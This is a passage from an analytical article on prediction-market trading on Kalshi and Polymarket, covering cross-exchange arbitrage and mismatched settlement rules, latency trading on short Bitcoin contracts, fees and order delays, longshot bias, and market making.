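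One obstacle is that the trader can't get the money back until both shares settle, because Polymarket won't exchange a pair for a dollar when one of the shares is on Kalshi. The payout then arrives on only one exchange. In the Senate example, the trader ends up with $1,000 at Kalshi and nothing at Polymarket, or the reverse, and must move money before doing the same trade again. Keeping a large gap closed for several months would therefore require a lot of capital that earns very little.

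Many traders also can't use both exchanges. Polymarket's app for Americans is separate from its main exchange and must follow the same rules as Kalshi. AIBM (2026), a US policy institute, cites an April report that Polymarket was seeking the CFTC's approval to bring the main exchange to the United States. In October, Gouker relayed a report that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into Americans' access to Polymarket. Kalshi requires named accounts and limits position sizes, which makes it harder for a few well-funded arbitrageurs to do as much arbitrage as many traders would.

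Gebele and Matthes argue that different beliefs can't plausibly explain the 2024 gaps, since everyone had the same news. That seems too strong. If American traders and foreign cryptocurrency traders disagreed about Donald Trump's chances, and few people could trade on both platforms, the disagreement could have lasted until election night.

An arbitrageur can also lose one side of the trade for legal reasons. In July 2026 Kalshi filed an emergency rule to close certain contracts involving Michigan residents early. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) blocked the rule and required Kalshi to honor the open trades. If the rule had taken effect, an affected trader with an offsetting position on Polymarket would have been left with an ordinary bet.

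### Contracts that look alike but settle differently

The most dangerous price gaps are between contracts that aren't really the same. Kalshi and Polymarket have both listed markets on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. Suppose a trader buys YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket for a high above 80 degrees. If Central Park reaches 79 and LaGuardia reaches 82, both shares are worthless. Gebele and Matthes' software classified these markets as identical, and so did the human checker.

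In the 2024 election, Polymarket's contract paid according to the television networks' calls, while Kalshi's paid according to who was inaugurated. If the networks had called the race for Trump but someone else had been inaugurated, a trader who held YES on Trump at Polymarket and NO at Kalshi would have collected on both shares, for a total of $2. A trader with the opposite pair would have received nothing. The first pair was therefore much safer, though not quite riskless, because the networks could also have called the race against Trump and he could still have taken office. The Kalshi share also tied up money until January. Gebele and Matthes calculate that the annual return on the price gap ranged from single digits, counting to the inauguration, to several hundred percent, counting to election night.

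Those pairs paid as expected, but the exchanges settled two well-known questions differently in 2026. After the Super Bowl, Kalshi decided that it was unclear whether Cardi B had "performed" and settled at the last price before it paused trading, which Fortune (2026) reports was 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. Polymarket resolved its contract to YES, and a trader disputed the result. The YES result seems to have stood, since Michigan Public (2026) later counted a Polymarket bet on her performing as correct.

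Three weeks later, US and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Kalshi had a contract titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", and many traders expected it to pay a dollar. But under its terms, if he left office only because he died, the contract would settle at the last price before his death. Kalshi told users that US law doesn't allow markets that let people profit from a death, according to WYSU (2026). The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* reports that Kalshi settled at 39.5 cents, while Polymarket resolved a similar contract to YES.

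This is what a pair of shares would have paid in each case, before any refunds:

| Contract | YES on Kalshi, NO on Polymarket | NO on Kalshi, YES on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Cardi B performs | 26 cents | $1.74 |
| Khamenei leaves office | 39.5 cents | $1.605 |

A trader who paid 96 cents for the first Khamenei pair would have lost 56.5 cents. The other pair would have made a large profit, but an arbitrageur probably would not have chosen it because of how the death clause affected prices.

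Suppose there is a 10% chance that a leader leaves office alive, a 20% chance that he dies in office and a 70% chance that he stays. A Polymarket YES share pays a dollar in the first two cases, so it is worth 30 cents. A Kalshi YES share pays a dollar in the first case, but if the leader dies, the holder gets back only the current price. Its fair price v satisfies v = 0.10 + 0.20v, which gives 12.5 cents.

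A trader who sees only the prices could buy YES on Kalshi for 12.5 cents and NO on Polymarket for 70, and expect a certain profit of 17.5 cents. The pair pays a dollar if the leader stays or leaves alive, but only 12.5 cents if he dies. The expected payout is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 82.5 cents, exactly what the pair costs. Both exchanges' prices are correct, and the apparent profit is compensation for the risk that the leader dies. The opposite pair costs 117.5 cents, so a trader looking for pairs priced below a dollar would not buy it.

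The actual payout was even harder to predict than this, because Kalshi could depart from the last traded price at its own discretion, according to the terms displayed on Solflare's *Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?* page. Kalshi issued conflicting clarifications and lost $2.2 million on the market, according to InGame. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that Polymarket's traders were still waiting on March 3, arguing over whether Khamenei was "out" by February 28, with more than $115 million wagered on the contract.

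Such disagreements are likely to recur. Days after the strikes, Kalshi filed an amendment adding its treatment of deaths to its rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

### Reading rules and managing money

Like other arbitrage, the Senate trade requires no forecasting skill, but it requires reading the contracts' rules very reliably. The profit is only about 1 cent per pair after fees, so a person or program that matches contracts correctly 98% of the time isn't accurate enough if half of the mistakes lead to pairs that pay nothing. Mistakes are also more likely among the pairs traders consider, because traders look for price gaps, and differences in the rules create them.

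A trader who finds a difference in the rules still needs some forecasting to decide whether to buy the pair anyway. For the Khamenei pair, that meant estimating the chance that he would die in office. A trader who can't estimate that better than the market can still do well by noticing the clause and not buying the pair.

The other skill is deciding where to put limited capital. A trader who earns 1% a week for six months makes about 26%, even without reinvesting. A pair that costs 90 cents after fees and takes six months to settle returns only 11% over the same period, though it earns ten times the profit of each weekly trade. To earn the higher return, the trader has to keep finding pairs that settle quickly and have cash ready on both exchanges when they appear.

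## Trading faster than the quotes: short Bitcoin contracts, news and live sports

A latency trader accepts a stale quote before the maker can react to public news. Unlike an arbitrageur, the trader does not need to find two prices that disagree.

Polymarket's short Bitcoin contracts are well suited to this. A YES share pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a 5- or 15-minute window than at the start, so the relevant news is the price itself, which large exchanges such as Binance publish many times a second. Polymarket launched the 15-minute contracts in September 2025 and the 5-minute contracts in February 2026. By early March, traders were exchanging $385 million a week in 5-minute contracts, mostly on Bitcoin, as Armani (2026) reports in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, an analysis of blockchain records for the data company Dune.

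### From a Bitcoin price move to a profit

Suppose a window has two minutes left and Bitcoin is exactly where it started. YES is worth about 50 cents, and a maker is offering shares at that price. Then Bitcoin rises by 0.015% on Binance.

Suppose Bitcoin's price changes over two minutes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1%, which is roughly realistic. A lead of 0.015% is then 0.15 standard deviations, which gives a 56% chance of finishing above the starting price. A program that tracks Binance can calculate this almost instantly and send an order for YES at 50 cents. The maker's program is probably tracking Binance too, and tries to cancel the offer. If the buyer's order arrives first, the buyer pays 50 cents for a share worth 56, and the maker's expected loss is 6 cents.

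A buyer who holds the share until the window closes gains or loses 50 cents, with an average gain of 6 cents. Selling early is safer, because once the makers have moved their quotes, the best bid might be 55 cents, and the buyer can lock in 5 cents after owning the share for about a second. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes programs that traded this way before Polymarket charged fees. They bought when the odds were near even and sold moments later. At least one account made thousands of these trades in a month, nearly all of them profitable.

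The same rise in Bitcoin adds more to the value of YES as the window nears its end. With 30 seconds left, the standard deviation of Bitcoin's remaining price change is only about 0.05%, so a lead of 0.015% makes YES worth 62 cents instead of 56.

*OpenMarket* (Young, 2026) measured how long Polymarket's quotes stay out of date, using recordings of Binance's and Polymarket's data feeds from February to May 2026. Bitcoin moved by at least 0.05% within a second on Binance 15,148 times. The best bid on Polymarket's 15-minute contract followed 4,272 of those moves within two seconds, with a median delay of 347 milliseconds. In many of the other cases, the contract may have been so close to decided that the move barely affected its value. The median delay is too short for a person to act on but gives a program plenty of time to trade.

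### Why speed can look like forecasting skill

The buyer's 56% is a better forecast than the 50-cent price only because it is newer. Anyone with Binance's data and a formula for the bell curve would get the same number. The buyer has no private beliefs, so someone using only public information would make the same profit.

The usual measures of skill don't distinguish this trade from skilled forecasting. If the buyer makes the trade a hundred times and YES pays 56 times, the profit is $6, the same as a forecaster who knew something about Bitcoin's future would have earned. The Brier score is misleading in the same way. The old price of 50% scores 0.25 and the buyer's 56% scores 0.2464 on average, so the buyer seems to have an accuracy edge of 0.0036. That edge disappears half a second later, when the makers quote around 56 cents.

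A fair comparison has to use a market price recorded after the market has had time to absorb the same news. Young made nearly that comparison. To trade these contracts, he trained a statistical model on 43 measures of activity on the two exchanges, such as recent price changes and the balance of buy and sell orders. He then tested the model on later data against Polymarket's midpoint price at the same instant. The price was slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.163 compared with the model's 0.165. Trades based on the model lost money in simulation after fees.

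This is consistent with the delay he measured. If quotes were out of date for 347 milliseconds after each of the 15,148 large moves, they were out of date for about a minute and a half per day in total. A model that Young tested at ordinary moments had little chance to benefit from outdated quotes, while a program built for speed could wait for them.

### Accounts that trade millions of times

The most detailed account of who profits is a May 2026 industry report, Doshi's *A Game of Volatility*, written for the crypto research firm Blockworks Research. It found 19 addresses with more than a million trades each in Polymarket's 15-minute contracts. All 19 were profitable, and together they made $11.4 million, or less than 60 cents per trade. Among accounts with between 1,000 and 9,900 trades, only 31% were profitable, and the average account lost $534.

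That every one of the 19 made money is less surprising than it sounds, because an account that keeps losing is likely to stop long before its millionth trade. Still, the total profit is large, and Doshi's description of how these accounts trade is useful. In the 15-minute contracts, 97.2% of their trades were part of a position with both YES and NO shares, compared with 31.5% for the smaller accounts. He sorted the most profitable strategies in the 5- and 15-minute contracts into four types:

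| Doshi's name | What the account does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Seer | Watches faster Bitcoin prices elsewhere and trades before Polymarket's quotes change | Competitors with faster connections |
| Harvester | Buys YES and NO at different moments, for less than $1 together | The price moves away before the second purchase |
| Scalper | Bids 98 or 99 cents for the side that has almost won, and buys from holders who want their money early | A reversal in the last seconds |
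| Flipper | Buys one side and resells it within the window, based on a prediction of Bitcoin's next move | The prediction is wrong |

Only the Seer makes the trade in the example above, usually while holding some of the other side as a hedge. But the Harvester and the Scalper also depend on speed. A Scalper has to be early in the queue because Polymarket fills orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis. The Flipper comes closest to forecasting.

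Doshi found the Harvester's strategy most often. The professional accounts in his study paid an average of 96.97 cents for a pair of YES and NO shares in the 15-minute contracts and 99.41 cents in the 5-minute ones. Both sides share a single order book, so an account has to buy one side and then wait to buy the other, which means the trade isn't true arbitrage.

Buying one side at a fair price and waiting for the other to get cheaper earns nothing on average. Suppose an account buys YES at its fair value of 48 cents and plans to buy NO at 49 cents, which requires YES to rise to 51. If the price is always fair and moves in small steps, the probability that YES reaches 51 before it becomes worthless is 48/51, or about 94%. The account gains 3 cents in those cases and loses 48 cents in the other 6%, so its average profit is zero even though most attempts end with a pair bought for 97 cents.

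So a low pair price doesn't show where the $11.4 million came from. The accounts must have bought shares for less than they were worth at the time, either by taking stale quotes or by posting offers and earning the spread. The 19 accounts were makers in 70% of their trades, so the spread was probably a large part of the profit. Doshi doesn't say how much each strategy earned, and Young's study supports only the claim that Polymarket's quotes lag behind Binance, not the profit figures.

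The Scalper's risk is easier to quantify. One account lost about $82,000 in a single window when Bitcoin reversed at the last moment. A trader who buys at 99 cents gains only 1 cent a share on a win, so recovering from a loss like that takes 99 successful windows of the same size. Late reversals weren't always chance. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found evidence that some traders pushed Bitcoin's price in the final seconds to win 5-minute contracts. This separate problem largely disappeared after Polymarket began settling on an average price in August 2026.

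### The taker fee

In January 2026 Polymarket introduced a fee for takers in its 15-minute crypto contracts and used it to pay rebates to makers. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets* gives three examples from the exchange's documentation. The fee on 100 shares was 20 cents at a price of 10 cents, $1.56 at 50 cents and a quarter of a cent at 99 cents. All three fit the formula 0.25 × (p(1 − p))² dollars per share, where p is the price in dollars.

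Polymarket's changelog lists the peak fee only as "1.56% at 50% probability". This agrees with the examples if the percentage refers to the $1 payout, which makes the fee 1.56 cents a share. If it refers to the 50 cents that the buyer pays, the fee was only 0.78 cents. Chepkova's figure of about 3.15% of a 50-cent contract supports the higher fee.

Polymarket has since adopted the simpler formula of a rate times p(1 − p). Polymarket's documentation from May 2026 puts the rate for crypto at 0.07. Since November 20, it has been 0.05 for the 5- and 15-minute Bitcoin contracts and 0.01 for all other crypto contracts, according to the current Polymarket schedule. This is the fee in cents per share on the short Bitcoin contracts:

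| Period | Price of 50 cents | 10 or 90 cents | 99 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| May 2026 | 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Since November 20, 2026 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

To break even on a share held until it settles, a taker needs a mispricing at least as large as the fee. In January, a buyer at 50 cents needed the share to be worth at least 51.56 cents. The buyer in the example, whose share was worth 56 cents, would have kept an average of 4.4 cents of the 6-cent difference. Selling to the new 55-cent bid would have incurred a second fee, and the two fees together would have reduced the gain from 5 cents to 1.9.

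Chepkova writes that the fee exceeded the typical profit on a latency trade and made the strategy unprofitable at scale. That is plausible for programs that earned a cent or two by buying and quickly reselling. But the fee mostly removes the reward for reacting to tiny moves in Bitcoin's price. Under the example's assumptions, Bitcoin has to rise by only 0.004% to cover the fee on a share that the buyer keeps. A rise of 0.05%, the smallest that Young counted as large, makes YES worth 69 cents, so buying at a stale offer of 50 cents would still be very profitable.

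Traders' later behavior fits this reading. Some people quoted by DeFi Rate expected profits to "shrink hard" for programs that only take offers, and wondered whether more of these programs would become makers. In Armani's data from February and March, programs were still taking offers in great numbers. Accounts that traded often and regularly enough to look automated made up 55% of takers' volume in 5-minute contracts and 62% in 15-minute ones, but only 31% in contracts lasting four hours or more. In the 5-minute contracts, 6,189 such accounts made 56 million trades in a month, or about 9,000 each, while the 43,898 casual accounts averaged four trades each. Polymarket collected $17.8 million in fees from its short crypto contracts in 83 days.

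The fee may even have discouraged casual traders more than fast ones. It takes about a quarter of a 6-cent advantage, but someone who buys at 50 cents on a hunch has no advantage to offset it. Polymarket introduced the fee one category at a time, so Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, looked for this effect by comparing markets before and after the change. Takers' orders became more one-sided, which researchers treat as a rough sign of informed trading, and the increase was largest in the short up-or-down contracts. In other markets, the estimated spread grew by about 0.8 cents. Qin and Yang suggest that casual traders left and better-informed ones stayed, but they warn that orders were already becoming more one-sided before the fee arrived, so the fee may not be the cause.

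### Giving makers time to react

Polymarket also slows takers down directly on some crypto and financial contracts. When an order would trade immediately, Polymarket holds it for a fraction of a second, then checks it again and matches it with whatever offers remain, according to its guide to orders. The maker can withdraw a stale quote during this delay.

Suppose the fastest buyer takes 20 milliseconds to react to a move in Bitcoin and the maker takes 120. Without a delay, the buyer gets the stale quote. If the exchange holds the buyer's order for 150 milliseconds, the trade can't happen until 170 milliseconds after the move, and by then the maker has canceled. A delay of 50 milliseconds would be too short, since the trade would happen after 70, before the maker could cancel.

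Polymarket has changed this delay several times. According to a report carried by the crypto exchange MEXC, traders noticed in February 2026 that a half-second delay had disappeared without an announcement. By June the delay was 250 milliseconds. Polymarket cut it to 50 milliseconds on August 17 and raised it to 150 on September 4.

On June 5, Polymarket also stopped letting traders cancel orders during the delay, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026). Until then, a program could send an order, watch Bitcoin's price for a quarter of a second, and cancel if it moved back.

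A maker can also update quotes more often. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, estimated how much this helps for ether, another cryptocurrency. Updating a quote every second instead of every twelve reduces the expected price change it misses by 84.5%. If price changes followed a bell curve, the reduction would be only 71%, because typical moves would grow with the square root of time. The actual reduction is larger because ether's price didn't change in 73% of seconds.

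But when all makers and takers become faster, they still race one another. Adadurov and colleagues cite an estimate that such races account for about 20% of trading volume in shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Some economists want exchanges to instead collect orders over a short interval and match them all at a single price, so that arriving a millisecond earlier brings no advantage.

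### Data releases, breaking news and live sports

A single piece of news can change the value of other contracts far more than a small move in Bitcoin changes the value of a Bitcoin contract. Suppose YES on "inflation above 3%" costs 60 cents just before the government publishes the figure. If the figure is 3.2%, the share is now worth a dollar. A program that reads the number and buys from a slow maker gains 40 cents, minus Polymarket's fee for economics contracts, which is only a quarter of a cent. The trade requires no estimate of probability or fair value. Makers have a good defense, though, because they know when the release is due and can withdraw their quotes beforehand.

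Trading on unscheduled news often requires some judgment. If a candidate dies or withdraws, the headline is enough to tell a trader that the candidate's YES shares are nearly worthless, but if the candidate is caught in a scandal, the trader has to estimate how much it matters. When a trader buys within seconds and is right, the profit may come from speed, skill or both. It helps to compare the trader's estimate with the price an hour later. If the estimate is no more accurate than that price, the profit came from speed.

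Some traders gain an advantage by going to look for information. Michigan Public reports that before the 2026 Super Bowl, one trader listened to the singer Charlie Puth rehearse the national anthem and made thousands of dollars by correctly guessing how long his performance would take. The trader's advantage was access, like that of the fraternity members who bet on Jeff Bezos's plans. This wasn't a latency trade, because the rehearsal was only evidence of how long the later performance would take.

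Live sports are closer to the Bitcoin case. A person or sensor at the stadium can report a goal within about a second, but people watching an internet stream may see it many seconds later. If the goal raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, a buyer who takes a stale offer at 50 cents has an expected gain of 25 cents. The buyer's probability also scores 0.0625 better than the old price on the Brier scale. This accuracy advantage is more than seventeen times the one in the Bitcoin example, and it comes entirely from hearing about the goal sooner.

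In Cheng and colleagues' data, linked basketball contracts typically stayed inconsistent for 16 seconds, which gives a rough idea of how slowly sports quotes can adjust. But those inconsistencies were arbitrage opportunities, so they don't measure what someone with a faster score feed could earn.

Fees do little to prevent this kind of trade. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) records that Polymarket raised its sports rate from 0.03 to 0.05 on July 10. At even odds, this increased the fee only from 0.75 to 1.25 cents. Delays are more effective. Polymarket's sports markets had a one-second delay in the spring, according to its documentation at the time, and the length now depends on the market. A one-second delay protects a maker whose score feed is nearly as fast as the buyer's, but not one watching a stream ten seconds behind the game. Polymarket also offers a free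 feed of live scores that any program can use, and it clears all standing orders when a game begins so that nobody can trade against a quote left over from the day before.

A delay can also favor some traders over others. Crypto.com, a US exchange that lists sports contracts, holds customers' sports orders for three seconds but exempts its market makers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). This gives market makers time to change their prices after a goal. If the exemption also covers orders that accept other people's offers, market makers can trade on the goal three seconds before any customer can.

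## Contracts that are already decided, and contracts that are predictably overpriced

Speed matters much less once everyone knows the result. A winning contract pays out only at resolution, so it can keep trading for hours or weeks after the event, usually at slightly less than a dollar. ReadWrite's *Polymarket Election Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket's election markets drew more than $600 million in trading volume, but that suspicious trades and post-election contracts raise questions about this figure.

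Some trading on Polymarket is wash trading, in which accounts trade back and forth with each other to create the appearance of activity. Columbia University researchers found that it may have made up around 60% of Polymarket's trading in December 2024, 5% in May 2025 and 20% in early October, according to Fortune (2025). A decided contract would suit wash trading well, because its price barely moves and the fee at 99 cents is tiny.

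### Buying at 99 cents

A trader who buys a decided contract at 99 cents gains 1 cent when it settles, or 1.01%. Whether this is a good return depends on how long settlement takes and how often something goes wrong. Before fees, the arithmetic is:

| Days until settlement | Return per year, if every share pays | Failure rate at which a 4% savings account does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369% | 1 in 101 |
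| 7 | 53% | 1 in 108 |
| 30 | 12% | 1 in 148 |
| 90 | 4.1% | 1 in 4,200 |

If one share in a hundred pays nothing, the trade only breaks even on average, however quickly the others settle. Polymarket's current taker fee for an election contract at this price is 0.05 cents, only a twentieth of the gain.

The seller is often someone who bought the share much earlier. A trader with 1,000 shares gives up $10 by selling at 99 cents, but gets $990 immediately. If the trader can earn more than 1% on that money before the contract settles, selling is the better choice. The seller also avoids waiting out Polymarket's challenge period and transfers the risk of an unexpected resolution to the buyer.

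Traders who bid 99 cents in the last seconds of a Bitcoin window can lose if the price reverses. After an election has ended, the main risk is that the contract's rules don't match what everyone believes happened. In Kalshi's contract on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office, for example, a trader who heard that he had died and bought YES at 99 cents would have received 39.5 cents, before any refund, because of the clause on deaths. It takes about 60 successful purchases at 99 cents to make up for that loss.

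Buying the winning side of a contract after the result is public requires no forecasting skill, only reading the rules. It is hard to say how much traders make this way, because the available figures combine decided contracts with ones that are merely very likely to pay. In Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data from November 2022 to March 2026, purchases at 90 cents or more made up 43% of the money spent, or $9.7 billion. If the buyers had held every share until it settled, they would have gained 0.83% before fees, or about $80 million. Even shares bought at 99 cents or more paid slightly more often than their prices implied.

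Some of this gain comes from people who bet on a late reversal. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, cite Page's finding that on InTrade, an older exchange, the losing team's contract was overpriced in the last 15 minutes of a game. They saw a similar pattern on Kalshi, where buyers of cheap contracts lost the most on the last day of trading.

### How overpriced the longshots are

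A trader can apply the same idea to undecided contracts by selling every longshot or buying NO on everything. This works only if unlikely outcomes are overpriced on average.

Bürgi and colleagues collected the last traded price of 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025, along with prices from up to ten days earlier. This gave them 313,972 prices, counting both the YES and the NO price of each trade. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets that were open for less than a day.

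Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money after fees. Buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit on average, though it is statistically clear only above 70 cents. The average return across all contracts was −20% before fees, even though one trader's loss is another's gain, because the average gives a 5-cent contract as much weight as a 95-cent one. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 2 cents on average, a 40% loss, and the buyer of the other side gains 2 cents on a 95-cent contract, a 2% gain. The average of those two returns is −19%.

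Takers lost 31% on average and makers lost 10%. Since makers also lost money on cheap contracts, the spread can't be the whole explanation. Becker's *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets* (2026), which Rivero-Wildemauwe cites, also breaks down wealth transfers on Kalshi by maker and taker, and by YES and NO.

Polymarket's longshots look less overpriced, and the result depends on how one takes the average. These are Rivero-Wildemauwe's returns for shares held until they settle, before fees:

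| What gets equal weight | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election. The average return on longshots can be negative across contracts but positive across events. For example, if buyers lose everything on nine longshots in one event and gain 150% on the only longshot in another, they lose 75% on the average contract but gain 25% on the average event. In the actual data, the average longshot lost 34% in events with more than 25 contracts and gained 40% in events with two to five.

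The 19.3% loss is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%, because a few large winning bets can change the total a lot. Excluding shares bought at 2 cents or less gives a more precise estimate, a loss of 24% with an interval from 13% to 35%.

It isn't obvious why Bürgi and colleagues found a much larger loss. They gave each price equal weight, so the closest Polymarket figure is the 6.3% loss per contract, which makes the disagreement even larger. Fees explain part of the difference, since Kalshi's taker fee on a 5-cent share is about a third of a cent, or 7% of the price. Their use of closing prices may explain another part, since many cheap contracts are almost certain to lose by then. The exchanges also list different contracts, and Polymarket's many sports contracts show no clear longshot bias.

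Money spent on Polymarket's political longshots lost 46% and money spent on crypto longshots lost 13%, while money spent on sports longshots gained 18%, with a very wide margin of error. Weather longshots gained 25% when each dollar is weighted equally but lost 25% when each contract is. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that earlier studies of American baseball and hockey betting found the reverse bias, in which favorites are overpriced. It also finds that the errors in sports prices grow and shrink as a game approaches, so a rule that works a week before the game may not work an hour before.

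### Why the bias exists, and whether YES is the problem

One cause is that traders have to wait for their money. Suppose everyone knows an event a year away won't happen. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere will pay only about 96 cents for NO, so YES costs about 4 cents even though it is worthless. Page and Clemen, whose work Bürgi and colleagues discuss, used this to explain why InTrade's prices were biased long before closing but not near it. The wait can't explain much of the Kalshi result, because those prices come from the last ten days before closing.

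Bürgi and colleagues instead built a model in which traders disagree and, on average, overestimate small chances. It fits the Kalshi data well if traders' average estimate lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, which puts a 5% chance at about 9%. Without this error, the model fits badly because it predicts that makers should earn the most on cheap contracts. But many other combinations of assumptions might also fit the data. On Polymarket, the gap between price and outcome, in percentage points, was largest around 35 and 60 cents and very small below 10 cents, though even a tiny error is a large percentage loss on a share that costs 1 or 2 cents.

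Bartlett and O'Hara say that Kalshi traders overbet on YES in markets that mostly settle NO. This could mean that people like betting on things happening, or that they overpay for longshots and most YES shares are longshots. Bürgi and colleagues' results point mainly to the second explanation. The straight line they fitted to the average profit on a YES share implies a loss of about 1.6 cents at a price of 5 cents, almost nothing at 50 cents and a gain of 1.5 cents at 95. A cheap NO share is therefore about as overpriced as a cheap YES share. Buying NO on everything works because a typical event has several possible outcomes, so most YES shares are cheap. Entertainment may be an exception, since the line for those contracts implies a loss of 1.8 cents on a YES share even at 50 cents.

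### What a blanket rule earns

Selling a longshot for 5 cents means buying the other side for 95, so the percentage losses of longshot buyers overstate the percentage return a seller can earn. On Polymarket, shares bought at 90 cents or more returned between 0.28% and 0.83% before fees. At the current rate for elections and sports, the taker fee on a 95-cent share is 0.25% of the price, which would take almost all the gain from a rule that puts the same amount into every contract.

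Makers, who post an offer and wait, avoid the fee and get better prices than takers, who accept an existing offer. Among buyers at 90 cents or more, makers gained 0.64% and takers lost 0.46% when every contract counts equally. When returns are weighted by dollars instead, both groups gained a little over 0.8%, so takers seem to have done worst in contracts where little money was at stake.

Accounts that appear to follow such a rule have earned less than others. Rivero-Wildemauwe identified accounts that, over the previous six months, had spent an unusually large share of their money on contracts priced at 90 cents or more. In the following month, their purchases in that range returned 0.25%, compared with 0.88% for other accounts. The other accounts were evidently better at choosing which favorites to buy, or when to buy them.

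The rule also produces many small gains and an occasional large loss. Suppose a trader buys one NO contract at 95 cents on each of a hundred events, and each event has a 3% chance of happening. The expected profit is $2, but the trader loses money if six or more of the events happen. The chance of a loss is about 8% if the events are independent, and larger if one surprise could cause several at once. On Kalshi, makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation on a single contract was 33%. A trader would need about 640 independent contracts for the expected return to be twice its standard error.

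A trader who sells every longshot will also sell to anyone with inside information. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time overall and 25% of the time in politics. A 25% success rate isn't suspicious on its own, since some of those contracts cost more than 25 cents. But political contracts often depend on a decision by one person or a small group, and a seller following a blanket rule can't avoid buyers who already know it.

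Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the bias has survived because of these risks, because traders may not have known about it, and because Kalshi's markets were small, with less than $9,000 staked on the median contract in their data. Kalshi has since grown enormously, so market size is now a weaker explanation for its most popular contracts. But heavy trading doesn't seem to remove the bias, which was only slightly weaker in Kalshi's busiest markets. On Polymarket, the contracts with the most previous trading had the largest longshot losses, at 29%. There is some evidence that the bias on Kalshi weakened in early 2025.

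### Whether this is forecasting skill

A trader can follow the rule without reading the question, using only the price and a published table of past results, so by the replacement test the profit doesn't come from forecasting.

On the other hand, good forecasters also start from how often similar things have happened and correct for known biases. Someone had to discover that low-priced political contracts are overpriced while low-priced sports contracts may not be, and correcting for this improves the forecasts. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that a market can be accurate overall and still have biased prices at the extremes.

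Correcting for the overpricing improves accuracy very slightly. If contracts priced at 5 cents win 3% of the time, the market's average Brier score on them is 0.0295. Forecasting 3% for all of them scores 0.0291, an edge of 0.0004. A forecaster who knows something about the individual events can do much better. Suppose ten of a hundred such contracts have a 21% chance of winning and the other ninety have a 1% chance. Someone who can tell the two groups apart scores 0.0255, an edge of 0.0040, ten times as large.

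A trader following the blanket rule buys NO at 95 cents on all one hundred contracts. The trader gains an average of 4 cents on each of the ninety and loses an average of 16 cents on each of the ten, so the average profit is 2 cents per contract. The skilled forecaster would buy YES on those ten, where knowledge is worth the most, so the rule puts the trader on the wrong side of them.

The rule can't identify these contracts because it gives the same answer for every contract with the same price. Someone applying the longshot correction to Kalshi's 3% price on German COVID cases might have lowered it to 2%, which would have worsened the Brier score from 0.94 to 0.96 when the contract resolved YES. On other contracts at the same price, the correction would usually have helped a little. A trader who knows only the rule can't forecast a question that has no market price.

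## Market making: earning from other traders' impatience and optimism

A market maker posts orders to both buy and sell, unlike a trader who only sells longshots. Suppose the maker bids 48 cents for a YES share and offers one at 52. If both orders fill, the maker earns 4 cents and has no shares left.

On Kalshi and Polymarket, selling YES at 52 cents is equivalent to buying NO at 48, so a market maker who also buys YES at 48 has paid 96 cents for a complete set. An arbitrageur can't get this price because YES and NO share one order book. The maker gets it by waiting for an impatient trader on each side.

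### When only one order fills

Buyers and sellers arrive at different times. Suppose several people sell to the maker before anyone buys, leaving it with 1,000 YES shares bought at 48 cents each. If the true chance of YES is 50%, the expected profit on these shares is $20, but the maker will either gain $520 or lose $480 if it holds them until the market resolves.

The usual remedy is to lower both prices, say to 46 and 50 cents. Sellers are then less likely to accept the bid, and buyers are more likely to accept the offer. The maker earns only 2 cents on each share it sells at 50, but gets rid of the risk sooner. In *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, Feil and Nendel (2026) work out how far a maker should move its prices, given its inventory, the current price and the time left. Their maker stops bidding when its inventory reaches a limit. In their simulations, this strategy was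 much less risky than one that ignored inventory, and gave up only a small part of the expected profit.

The maker in this model has no forecast of its own and treats the market price as the true probability. The model also assumes that the people who trade with the maker don't know where the price will go next. Managing inventory may take no forecasting, but it is easier than a maker's other problem, which is trading with people who do know.

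### The spread that covers informed traders

The harder problem is adverse selection, the risk of trading with people who know more. In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom described how a dealer can survive it. The dealer can't tell which traders are informed, but can charge everyone enough that gains from the uninformed cover losses to the informed.

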